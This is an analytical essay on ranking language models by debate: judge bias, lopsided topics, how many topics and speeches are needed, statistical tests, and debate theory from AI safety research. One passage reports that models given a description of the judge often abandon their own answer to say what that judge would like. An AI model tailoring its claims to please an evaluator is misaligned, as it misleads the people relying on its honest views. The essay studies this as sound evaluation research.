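Carro and colleagues think that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in how often it picked the same side. They didn't measure those beliefs, and the judge may often have picked that side because almost anyone would. Many of the questions came from a collection that includes dilemmas in which one action is plainly more acceptable than the other. The researchers also started with 300 questions and kept only the 145 on which none of the four debaters changed its answer after a rewording. Questions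 with obvious answers are more likely to pass that filter than difficult ones.

### Questions that divide people but not models

Questions that do divide people would be a useful comparison. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected such questions from ten sources, covering moral dilemmas, personal tastes, social customs, unsolved scientific questions and political controversies. Where a source recorded human answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people had given the same answer.

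The study tested five models in different roles. When a model answered a question directly, it could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. In the debates, two copies of the model argued opposite sides over three turns, and a third copy judged the debate by picking a winner or declaring a tie. The judge read the arguments in both orders to cancel out any preference for the side presented first or second.

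The models were usually neutral when they answered directly, but much less often when they judged debates. On the political and other controversial questions, GPT-4o's share of neutral responses was 58 percentage points lower as a judge than when answering directly. The drop was 75 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 35 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of any model. So a model that declines to take sides when a user asks about a controversy may still pick a winner when it judges a debate on the same question.

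However, a judge can consider a question open and still find that one debater argued better. If the better debater is sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, the topic is balanced. Neutrality scores don't distinguish such a topic from one on which the judge always backs the same answer.

To see whether the speeches mattered, Radharapu and colleagues also paired each judge with debaters from each of the five models. Depending on the debaters, GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of debates, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%. The researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. The tie rates only partly support this. They depend far more on the judge than on the debaters, but two judges with the same tie rate could favor opposite answers.

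Their examples of verdicts are more direct evidence of the judges' opinions. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, judges tended to answer "no". On American political disputes, they often relied on constitutional precedent. They favored watching sports on television because it is convenient. Habits like these would make a topic lopsided even if both debaters did equally well and people were divided on the question.

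A smaller test shows that the judge's opinion does not fully explain the one-sided results either. When the researchers replaced the full answers with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and mostly treated them as equal. A judge that based its choice only on which side it agreed with could still have chosen between them. GPT-4o apparently needed some argument before it would prefer one side, although its instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness and depth may have contributed to that result.

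### Debaters that don't want to argue their side

One side might also lose because the model assigned to it argues poorly. Developers train models to avoid harm as well as falsehood, so a model may argue weakly for a position that seems harmful. Fighting in hockey and dissecting animals are plausible examples, and the permissive side lost all 16 self-play debates on both. To guard against weak advocacy, Radharapu and colleagues used another copy of the model as a critic, which checked that each answer stuck to its side without conceding to the other.

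Outright refusals seem to have been rare in the 2024 debates. GPT-4 gave 800 scores in the self-play tables, and only one was below 6, a 5 for Side 2 on whether golf is a sport. A model that refused to argue would probably have scored even lower. A halfhearted speech is harder to detect because it could still earn a 7 and lose by a point, as losing sides usually did.

Carro and colleagues tested more directly whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief, a method they call relatively weak. All four models had higher ratings when they defended that answer than when they defended the opposite one. The same pattern appeared when a single model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

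Models do not seem to argue halfheartedly against their own beliefs. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat more often judged the argument against the model's belief to be clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

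The models seem to have argued quite well for answers they didn't give themselves, but lost anyway. The researchers suggest a parallel with people, for whom lying takes effort and can lead to longer and more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far it applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that the judge often shared the debaters' beliefs, so a model would win more often when arguing for its own answer because the judge liked that answer, however good the speeches were. The study can't confirm this without knowing what Claude 3.5 Haiku believed, and GPT-5-chat may have had preferences of its own. But lack of effort doesn't easily explain why the arguments for answers the models hadn't given were rated better and won less often.

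Letting models choose their own sides would not solve the problem. Carro and colleagues tried this too, and gave the models a description of the judge designed to clash with the model's belief. The models then frequently abandoned their own answer for one the judge would like, which they rarely did without a description. An evaluator who lets debaters choose would therefore be testing, in part, how well they guess the judge's opinion.

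### Comparison with human debates

People's opinions on a motion also change together with their verdicts on the debate. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 Oxford-style debates, formal debates in which one side supports a motion and the other opposes it, against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing which speaker was the model, and recorded their own position on the motion before and after. The model won 51.2% of the time. Raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the humans, but no better on most aspects of substance, such as evidence and originality.

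After a debate, raters' opinions tended to move toward the side they had chosen as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. This suggests that they weren't just voting for their existing opinions, which would then have had less reason to change. But some favoritism is still possible, since a rater who already leaned toward one side could have named it the winner and come away more convinced.

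With 100 debates and 20 opponents, each person debated the model only about five times. If the motions were as lopsided as the topics in the 2024 study, drawing the easier side by luck could noticeably change one person's record against the model. This luck matters less over all 100 debates, provided the model didn't get the easier side more often than its opponents did.

Results from human debating tournaments could show how lopsided motions are when people both argue and judge. If 32 teams debate the same motion in pairs, they produce 16 results, as many as each topic has in the self-play tables. The teams differ in skill, but drawing sides at random keeps those differences from consistently favoring one side. Moniri and colleagues don't compare their results with tournament results, so it is unclear whether people would have split more evenly over hockey fights or the penny.

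## How the choice and number of topics affect the ranking

A topic that favors one side mostly wastes debates, and a short calculation shows how many. It doesn't have to distort the ranking, because the models swap sides and each gets the easier side once.

### What a side swap can and can't fix

Suppose one model has a skill advantage of $d$ over its opponent, and the topic gives one of its sides an advantage of $s$. Both are on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry formula. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns log-odds into a probability, so the better model wins with probability $\sigma(d+s)$ from the favored side and $\sigma(d-s)$ from the other. If the two debates are independent, then

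$$\Pr(\text{wins both}) = \sigma(d+s)\,\sigma(d-s), \qquad \Pr(\text{loses both}) = \sigma(-d-s)\,\sigma(s-d).$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, the first probability divided by the second is

$$e^{d+s} \times e^{d-s} = e^{2d}.$$

When a topic produces a winner, the odds that the winner is the better model don't depend on how much the topic favors one side.

What $s$ does change is how often there is a winner at all. Adding the two probabilities and simplifying gives

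$$\Pr(\text{decided}) = \frac{\cosh d}{\cosh d + \cosh s}, \qquad \text{where } \cosh x = \tfrac{1}{2}(e^x + e^{-x}).$$

A model with a lead of $d = 0.5$, or about 87 Elo points, wins 62% of debates on a balanced topic. With $s = 0$, one of the two models wins from both sides on about 53% of topics. With $s = 3$, where the favored side wins 95% of debates between equals, this happens on about 10% of topics. An evaluator would need about five times as many of these lopsided topics to learn the same amount.

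| Skill gap $d$ | $s = 0$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 42% | 23% | 10% |
| 1 | 61% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 79% | 71% | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 91% | 87% | 73% | 50% |

Swapping sides also works when models argue one side better than the other, as the small and large models did on whether AI is good for society. If each model has a separate skill for each side, like the two ratings Khan and colleagues used for right and wrong answers, then by the same algebra the odds depend on each model's total skill over the two sides.

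When some models are better on some topics, $d$ changes from topic to topic, and the ranking depends on the mix of topics. If one model is better at arguing about schools and another at arguing about sport, a list with more school topics will favor the first model. Making the list longer in the same proportions doesn't correct this, but it makes the result look more certain.

One topic in the 2024 debates may have favored Llama-2-13b. With GPT-4 judging, Llama-3-70b beat Llama-2-13b on 13 topics and lost on one, whether the United States should keep daylight saving time. When Llama-3-70b judged its own debates against Llama-2-13b, it also gave both debates on that topic to Llama-2-13b. This could still be luck, since a search through hundreds of results will turn up some odd ones.

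### How many pairs each topic separated

A topic's separating power is the share of model pairs whose contest on that topic is decided. Moniri and colleagues published enough results to calculate this share for all 25 of their topics. The count below leaves out GPT-4, because it won nearly everything and the table of its debates with Mixtral is a copy of another table. The other eight models form 28 pairs, and each pair has one contest per topic, for a total of 700 contests.

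The published tables contain other errors, mainly in the column for the overall winner on each topic. This column twice names a winner although each model won one debate. It records a tie on homework although Llama-2-70b won both debates against Llama-3-70b. It also credits Mixtral with three topics on which GPT-3.5 did better. The count therefore uses the winners of the individual debates, and a win plus a tie is enough to win a topic.

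By this count, 270 of the 700 contests (39%) had a winner. The eight topics that went 16 to 0 in self-play accounted for about a third of the contests but only about an eighth of those with a winner. On these topics, 34 of 224 contests (15%) had a winner, compared with 236 of 476 (50%) on the other 17.

| Topic | Self-play split (Side 1 to Side 2) | Pairs separated, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the Olympics a benefit for their hosts? | 6 to 10 | 20 |
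| Should governments use language models for advice? | 10 to 6 | 19 |
| Should Halloween move to Saturday? | 15 to 1 | 19 |
| Is social media good for society? | 3 to 13 | 18 |
| Is homework beneficial? | 9 to 7 | 16 |
| Is artificial intelligence good for society? | 8 to 8 | 14 |
| Should bottled water be banned? | 15 to 1 | 11 |
| Should fighting be allowed in hockey? | 0 to 16 | 6 |
| Should the penny stay in circulation? | 0 to 16 | 3 |
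| Can alternative energy replace fossil fuels? | 16 to 0 | 2 |
| Is the internet "making us stupid"? | 1 to 15 | 1 |

All 34 decisions on lopsided topics went to the model that ranked higher in the end, as did 226 of the 236 decisions on the other topics. This is partly circular, because the same decisions produced the ranking. Still, it fits the derivation, in which the problem with lopsided topics is that they provide little information rather than misleading results.

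The Halloween topic is the exception. In self-play it was as lopsided as the internet topic, though in the opposite direction, but it separated 19 pairs while the internet topic separated one. Under the formula, the typical skill gap must be about 600 Elo points for a topic that lopsided to separate two-thirds of pairs, compared with less than 300 for the Olympics topic. So models seem to differ more in how well they argue about Halloween than about most topics, perhaps because inventiveness helps on the harder side. A lopsided self-play result is therefore a useful warning about a topic, but it isn't enough to decide whether to keep it.

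The eight topics that separated the most pairs were the Olympics, advice to governments, Halloween, social media, fur, homework, school uniforms and college. These eight alone would have given the same winner as the full list in 27 of the 28 pairs, with 16 debates per pair instead of 50. The remaining pair, Llama-2-70b and Mixtral, tied on both lists. By contrast, 11 of the 28 pairs would have had no decided topic if the list had contained only the eight topics that went 16 to 0.

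The comparison suggests that one list of ordinary debating questions can order almost every pair of models while another of the same length leaves more than a third of the pairs unordered. But nobody could have picked the best eight topics in advance, and a list chosen to fit one set of debates will look better on those debates than on new ones.

### How little some places rest on

GPT-3.5 finished one place above Llama-2-70b because it won two topics to one, with 22 tied. The sign test sets the ties aside and calculates how often a fair coin would split the decided topics at least that unevenly. Three tosses always split at least 2 to 1, so the result is no evidence that either model is better.

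A result of 6 to 0 passes the usual 5% threshold, because the chance that six coin tosses all land the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 1/32$, or about 3%. A result of 5 to 0 just misses it, at 1/16, or about 6%. With this test, an evaluation therefore needs at least six decided topics to separate two models, even if the same model wins every one.

The table applies the test to each pair of neighbors in the ranking.

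| Neighbors, higher-ranked first | Topics won | Topics tied | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Llama-3-70b | 13 to 0 | 12 | 0.0002 |
| Llama-3-70b and GPT-3.5 | 5 to 0 | 20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b | 2 to 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Llama-2-70b and Mixtral | 2 to 2 | 21 | 1 |
| Mixtral and Llama-2-13b | 5 to 0 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-7b | 6 to 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-13b | 7 to 2 | 16 | 0.18 |
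| Vicuna-13b and Vicuna-7b | 3 to 0 | 22 | 0.25 |

Only two of the eight pass. In one case, the individual debates don't even support the published order. The summary table that Moniri and colleagues used for their ranking shows Llama-2-70b beating Mixtral by two topics to one, but each model won two topics in the individual debates, so they should share fourth place. This was one of the three pairings on which the debates disagreed with Chatbot Arena.

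The order of two models is much more reliable when they are further apart in the ranking. Of the 28 pairs without GPT-4, 20 pass the test, several by a wide margin, such as Llama-3-70b's 23 to 0 win over Vicuna-7b. So 25 topics were enough to sort these models into rough tiers but mostly not enough to order them within a tier.

When two models are close, their results against other opponents can help rank them. Against the seven models that both faced, GPT-3.5 won 47 topics and lost 21, while Llama-2-70b won 43 and lost 32. (GPT-3.5's three wins and one loss against Mixtral are again counted from the individual debates.) This favors GPT-3.5, though mostly because it lost to GPT-4 by a smaller margin. A Bradley-Terry rating uses this indirect evidence automatically.

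For the two models with $d = 0.5$, the better one should win about 73% of decided topics, since its odds of winning each one are $e^{2d}$, or about 2.7 to 1. To have an 80% chance of passing the sign test when comparing the two directly, an evaluator needs roughly 35 decided topics. That takes about 65 balanced topics, or about 340 topics with $s = 3$. With a list as short as 25 topics, the order of closely ranked models means very little.

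### More topics or more debates on each

An organizer with money for more debates can add topics or repeat the existing ones. Let a model's score against a given opponent be the share of debates it wins. With $n$ topics and $r$ debates on each, half from either side, the variance of that score is

$$V = \frac{A}{n} + \frac{B}{nr}.$$

$A$ measures how much the model's long-run share of wins varies from topic to topic. $B$ is the remaining noise. Repeating a debate on the same topic with the same sides can produce a different winner, because the models write new speeches and the judge may read them differently. The square root of $V$ is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get over an unlimited number of similar topics.

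Suppose $A = 0.09$ and $B = 0.16$, which are made-up values that add up to the variance of a coin toss. Two plans that each cost 200 debates per pair then compare as follows:

- 25 topics with 8 debates each: $V = 0.09/25 + 0.16/200 = 0.0044$, a standard error of 0.066.
- 100 topics with 2 debates each: $V = 0.09/100 + 0.16/200 = 0.0017$, a standard error of 0.041.

The second term is the same in both because it depends only on the total number of debates. The whole gain comes from the first term, which repeating debates on the same topics does not reduce. With 25 topics, the standard error would stay above 0.06 even after a million debates.

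We can also convert the 200 debates to an equivalent number of independent ones by dividing by the design effect from survey statistics. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, gives the design effect as $1 + \rho(r-1)$, where $r$ is the number of debates per topic and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same topic. Here $\rho = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36$, so eight debates on each of 25 topics are equivalent to about 57 independent debates, and two on each of 100 topics are equivalent to about 147.

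The real value of $B$ may be smaller than 0.16. When models debated themselves, the same side won the repeat in 178 of 200 cases. If a side wins with probability $p$, two runs have different winners with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average of $p(1-p)$ was about 0.055. Noise between two different models could be larger, but if it is similar, a repeat would usually have the same winner as the first debate. There is no matching estimate of $A$, because no two different models debated a topic from the same sides more than once.

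The formula is standard. Miller (2024) derived it for question-and-answer benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. In his worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

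Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to make results more repeatable. In his example of a true-or-false test, a model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right at a low temperature, and one that would answer correctly 40% of the time never does. This removes the noise within questions but triples the variation between them. Similarly, a judge that slightly prefers one side of a topic could pick that side every time at a low temperature, which would make a mildly uneven topic useless.

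### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Researchers have measured both terms on coding benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%, and the most erratic model's by 23%. When the researchers allowed for the choice of problems, they couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on their leaderboard. They advise running two or three repeats as a pilot to learn how large each kind of noise is, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

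*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to find the opposite. In comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, rerunning a model typically produced more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the noise from the choice of questions was usually less than half as large as the noise from rerunning a model.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' split describes a single model's score, which varies with the difficulty of the problems. Wang looked at the difference between two models that had answered the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels. Debates are closer to Wang's case, since both models always face the same topic, and swapping sides cancels the advantage the topic gives to one side. $A$ therefore reflects only how much one model's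 lead over another depends on the topic. That may be small, in which case repeating debates on a good list would be less wasteful than Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest.

Even then, repeats can only come close to matching new topics for the same number of debates. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about evaluations judged by a model, where more items reduce the variation between items, but more repeats reduce only part of the noise from calling the judge.

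The case for repeats depends on what a topic costs. Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of repeats when each new problem costs $c_p$ and each run costs $c_g$. In the notation used here, it is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{B}{A} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With the made-up values above, if a topic costs as much as ten debates, the best plan is about four debates per pair of models. If a topic costs nothing, the best plan is only two debates, with the sides swapped. Every pair uses the same topic, so with nine models the cost of writing it is spread over 36 pairs. A topic would then have to cost as much as about 160 debates before four debates per pair became a better plan than two. People can probably write a debate question for less than that, so the 2024 study could have afforded a longer list even without a topic generator.

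More elaborate ways of dividing the budget can do better still. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per model between new tasks and repeats on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Compared with choosing at random, their method narrowed the margin of error for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 31%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds a third option, varying the wording of the prompt. On MMLU, adding questions reduced the error only until the questions ran out, while a plan that also varied the wording roughly halved the error at large budgets. For debates, this suggests rewording a motion before repeating it word for word.

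Different wordings of one motion don't count as separate topics, though. Miller points out that a model tends to get questions about the same passage of text all right or all wrong, and that ignoring this can make the standard error look three times smaller than it is. Debate topics can overlap in the same way. The 2024 list has one question about school dress codes and another about school uniforms, though their overlap seems mild. The two topics separated 13 and 16 pairs, and nine of those pairs were the same. Unrelated topics would have shared seven or eight. But if a topic generator produced 20 variations on school clothing, they would count as far fewer than 20 separate topics.

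### Testing a ranking by resampling topics

The variance formula covers one score at a time. To see how far a whole ranking depends on the topic list, an evaluator can resample the topics, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap. It works like this:

1. Draw 25 topics at random from the 25 on the list, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the debates on each drawn topic together, for every pair of models, and recompute the ranking.
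3. Do this a few thousand times and record how often each model finishes above each other model.

The second step matters most because drawing individual debates instead would treat 50 debates on 25 topics as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of pooling made the margin of error for predicting results on new problems about half as wide as it should be.

A binomial calculation puts GPT-3.5 ahead of Llama-2-70b in 61% of resamples, behind it in 18%, and level with it in 21%. Reporting these percentages is more honest than just ranking the two models third and fourth.

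Resampling can also overstate certainty when few topics are decided. Llama-3-70b beat Mixtral by 6 to 0 with 19 ties, so it leads in every resample that includes at least one of those six topics, which is 99.9% of them. The sign test gives a much less certain result for 6 to 0, with a p-value of about 3%. Resampling only reuses the existing topics, and Mixtral won none of them, so it can't account for the possibility that Mixtral would win a new one. *GYROval* repeats a related warning from statistics that standard methods for grouped data tend to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups, and a list of 25 topics is well below that.

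None of this matters if an organization only wants to know which model argues best on exactly these 25 motions. The list is then no longer a sample, so $A$ drops out of the formula and only the noise within topics remains. A debating club choosing a practice partner for next month's motions might be in this position. $A$ stays in the formula for anyone who wants to say that one model debates better than another in general.

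### Lessons from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on the same problem for half a century. In their field, a topic is something a person wants to find out. Each system returns a list of documents for each topic, people judge which ones are relevant, and the system's score is an average over topics. The judging is expensive, so researchers have always been under pressure to use fewer topics.

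Estimates of how many topics are enough have varied widely, and *A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009) reviews several of them. In 1976, Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen thought that fewer than 75 were of little use and that 250 were usually acceptable. A study in 2000 recommended at least 25 and preferably 50, while one in 2008 recommended 150. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) summarizes more recent work that puts the number in the hundreds. It concludes that the estimates differ mostly because of how similar the compared systems are, since a small difference takes more topics to detect. The 2024 debates fit this well, because the same 25 topics easily separated Llama-3-70b from Vicuna-7b but could barely separate GPT-3.5 from Llama-2-70b.

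In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used results from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, to measure how often a different set of topics of the same size would reverse the conclusion about which of two systems was better. They measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger sets. Reversals were more common than they had expected. Nobody has published the same test for debates, though it needs only two separate lists of topics and the same models.

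Evaluating debates may well take more topics than evaluating search engines. A search score for one topic can take many values, whereas a pair of debates with the sides swapped ends in a win, a loss or, most often, a tie. Cruder measures need more topics in search too. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, warned that scoring systems only on their first ten results requires many more than 50 queries, or a very large difference between the systems.

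The choice of topics can matter as much as the number. Guiver and colleagues took 96 sets of search results on 50 topics and looked for smaller sets of topics that reproduced the scores from all 50. To reach a correlation of 0.95 with the full set, they needed 6 topics if they chose the best ones, 22 if they chose at random and 41 if they chose the worst. The best and worst sets are extremes among an enormous number of possible sets, so some of the advantage of the best six is luck. In *Fewer Topics?*, Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues later used larger collections and again found small subsets that ranked systems as accurately as the full set.

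Research on search evaluation also supports using many topics with few judgments each. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) reports that in earlier experiments, 250 topics with only 20 relevance judgments each were the most cost-effective. But the paper also argues that such comparisons should include the cost of developing each topic and the time judges need to become familiar with it. That time doesn't apply to debates judged by a language model, which doesn't need to get used to a new motion.

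### Choosing topics while the evaluation runs

Instead of fixing the list in advance, an evaluator can use an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far, as some school exams do. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, reports trying such a test with seven open models on eight benchmarks. The test stops when further questions would barely improve the estimate. It also uses several wordings of each question, but the paper found that adding questions reduces the variance most.

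An adaptive debate evaluation could start every pair on a short list of topics with high separating power, then give more topics only to pairs that remain close. In the 2024 study, this would have avoided most of the debates between Llama-3-70b and Vicuna-7b, which hardly needed 25 topics to separate, and left more for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b. It would also give pairs unequal numbers of debates, and Bradley-Terry ratings were less reliable under that condition in the University of Michigan's tests. If close pairs debate different topics from the rest, a model's rating again depends partly on which topics it got. Giving all the close pairs the same extra topics, in the same order, would at least keep the comparisons among them fair.

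## Whether the topic determines how long a debate should be

After choosing the topics, an organizer has to decide how many words each speech should have, how many speeches each debate should have, and how many debates to run. Moniri and colleagues used four speeches for every topic, from fossil fuels to Santa Claus. They asked the models to be concise but set no word limit.

### What each length costs

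The number of debates is the number of model pairs times topics times two. The 2024 study had 1,800 debates, with 7,200 speeches. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) compared 11 models on 50 questions in 5,500 debates, which matches the same formula.

As a debate gets longer, the amount of reading grows faster than the amount of writing. Each debater reads everything said so far before it speaks, and the judge reads the whole debate. If a debate has $T$ speeches of $w$ words each, the models together read $wT(T+1)/2$ words. With 150-word speeches, a four-speech debate takes 600 words of writing and 1,500 of reading. Doubling the debate to eight speeches doubles the writing to 1,200 words but raises the reading to 5,400.

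On a fixed budget, longer debates leave less money for topics. Fifty topics with two speeches each require the same number of speeches as 25 topics with four, but the debaters have fewer earlier speeches to read. New topics usually make a ranking more reliable, so extra speeches are worth paying for only if they help the judge tell the models apart.

An organizer can also run fewer debates by not pairing every model with every other. Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters in a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records. Each debater met four opponents, so there were 40 pairings instead of the 190 in a round-robin.

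### Why some topics could need more speeches

A debater on "Should Halloween be moved permanently to Saturday?" can cover children's safety, school the next morning and tradition in one speech. Once the opponent has replied to each point, there is probably little left to add. A debate on "Can alternative energy effectively replace fossil fuels?" could go on for longer. The answer may depend on whether storage can cover a windless week, which depends on battery prices, which depend on the supply of metals. The debaters may need several turns to reach their underlying disagreement.

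*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems, gave a theoretical account of this. In its example, Alice and Bob argue about where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and she takes the lead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he leads again. Bob wins if the debate stops after two or four speeches, and Alice wins if it stops after three.

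To make the idea exact, they replace the human judge with a fast program $H$, which reads the question $q$ and the speeches and outputs 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins a debate of two speeches exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

which means that she has a speech $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. A third speech adds another "there exists", a fourth adds another "for all", and so on. Each added speech lets the debaters settle a class of questions at least as large as before:

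- With no speeches, the judge can settle the questions in P, which a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- With one speech, the class is NP, where the program only has to check an answer that someone else found.
- If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the question, the class is PSPACE. It contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

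Counting prime numbers shows how a question can need many speeches. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to about a million ($2^{20}$) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. This takes 20 halvings, with two speeches for each. After only four speeches, the debaters would still be arguing about more than 260,000 numbers.

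In this theory, the number of available arguments doesn't matter much, because the debaters follow only one line of argument. A debater who refutes one of the opponent's claims doesn't need to answer the others. Irving and his co-authors note that human debating competitions, by contrast, penalize debaters who leave arguments unanswered. In the 2024 study, the instructions given to GPT-4 listed rebuttal among the criteria but didn't say that one refutation was enough. Under rules like those, a topic with many separate arguments may need longer speeches, while a topic with a long chain of sub-questions needs more speeches.

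Some questions will need a longer debate than any practical limit allows. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question cannot be settled in the time available, and have the judge reward that argument if it succeeds. In a debate of 100 moves about who wins a game, for instance, Alice can claim that the game will last longer than that. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice was right. The 2024 debates did not give debaters this option.

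### Later theory on the cost of a debate

A long debate doesn't have to mean a lot of reading for the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge has to look at. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a calculation with $s$ simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then checks that step's two inputs and its output, which takes

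$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits in total. For a calculation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits. But Alice has written a million, and the saving depends on Bob being able to find the error. A language model that reads the entire transcript before judging saves nothing.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how the amount of work a debate requires can depend on the particular question. In its example, a claim is true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list. If Bob picks a paper from the list at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding one that is wrongly listed. With ten independent picks, his chance of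 finding at least one is at least about 94%.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. If she is wrong about even one of them, she loses her majority, so Bob may have to check all 50. If she is wrong about exactly one and he checks only ten, he has a 20% chance of finding it.

Some arguments have several layers, with each sub-claim resting on others. If Bob has a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false claim in each of $d$ layers, the number of debates needed grows roughly as $\rho^d$. With three layers, that is 64 for $\rho = 4$ and 125,000 for $\rho = 50$. Li and colleagues prove that no method that uses people's verdicts, but no information about how they reach them, can do substantially better. Their own rules avoid the worst cases by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

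Both of Alice's claims concern the same question. How much debate they need depends on how the evidence divides, so an organizer can't work it out from a topic's wording.

A larger gap between these theories and model ranking is that the theories concern how long strong debaters take to establish the right answer, while a ranking requires only enough speeches to show which debater is better. A weak model may be clearly worse from its opening speech, even on a question that would take 40 speeches to settle.

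### Experiments with the number of speeches

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. One program argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that couldn't see the picture.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer first |
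|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Two more pixels raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the liar could change its answer, but by only about 4 when it couldn't. Debates with assigned sides are more like the second case, which may mean they can be fairly short. However, each number of pixels had its own separately trained judge, so the judges differed too.

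They also broke down the six-pixel results by lie and found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a result by topic, but without the same breakdown for four pixels, it doesn't show whether those digits need a longer debate.

With language models, more rounds often don't help. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds on their reading questions, where a round is one speech from each side, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second. The researchers think better quotations from the debater with the right answer would have lessened the decline. In the debates they examined that human judges got wrong, this debater often repeated earlier quotations instead of presenting new evidence.

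Human judges may want longer debates than model judges need. Sixteen of the human judges filled in a questionnaire partway through the project. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. These answers don't show that they would have judged longer debates more accurately.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives results for zero to five rounds of debate among models judging responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

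| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The paper attributes the decline after the third round to noise and accumulated errors, but the drop is so small that it could be due to chance.

On code and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change in the judge's performance when they removed the rebuttals. A single independent critique of the proposed answer provided most of the benefit of a debate and used less compute.

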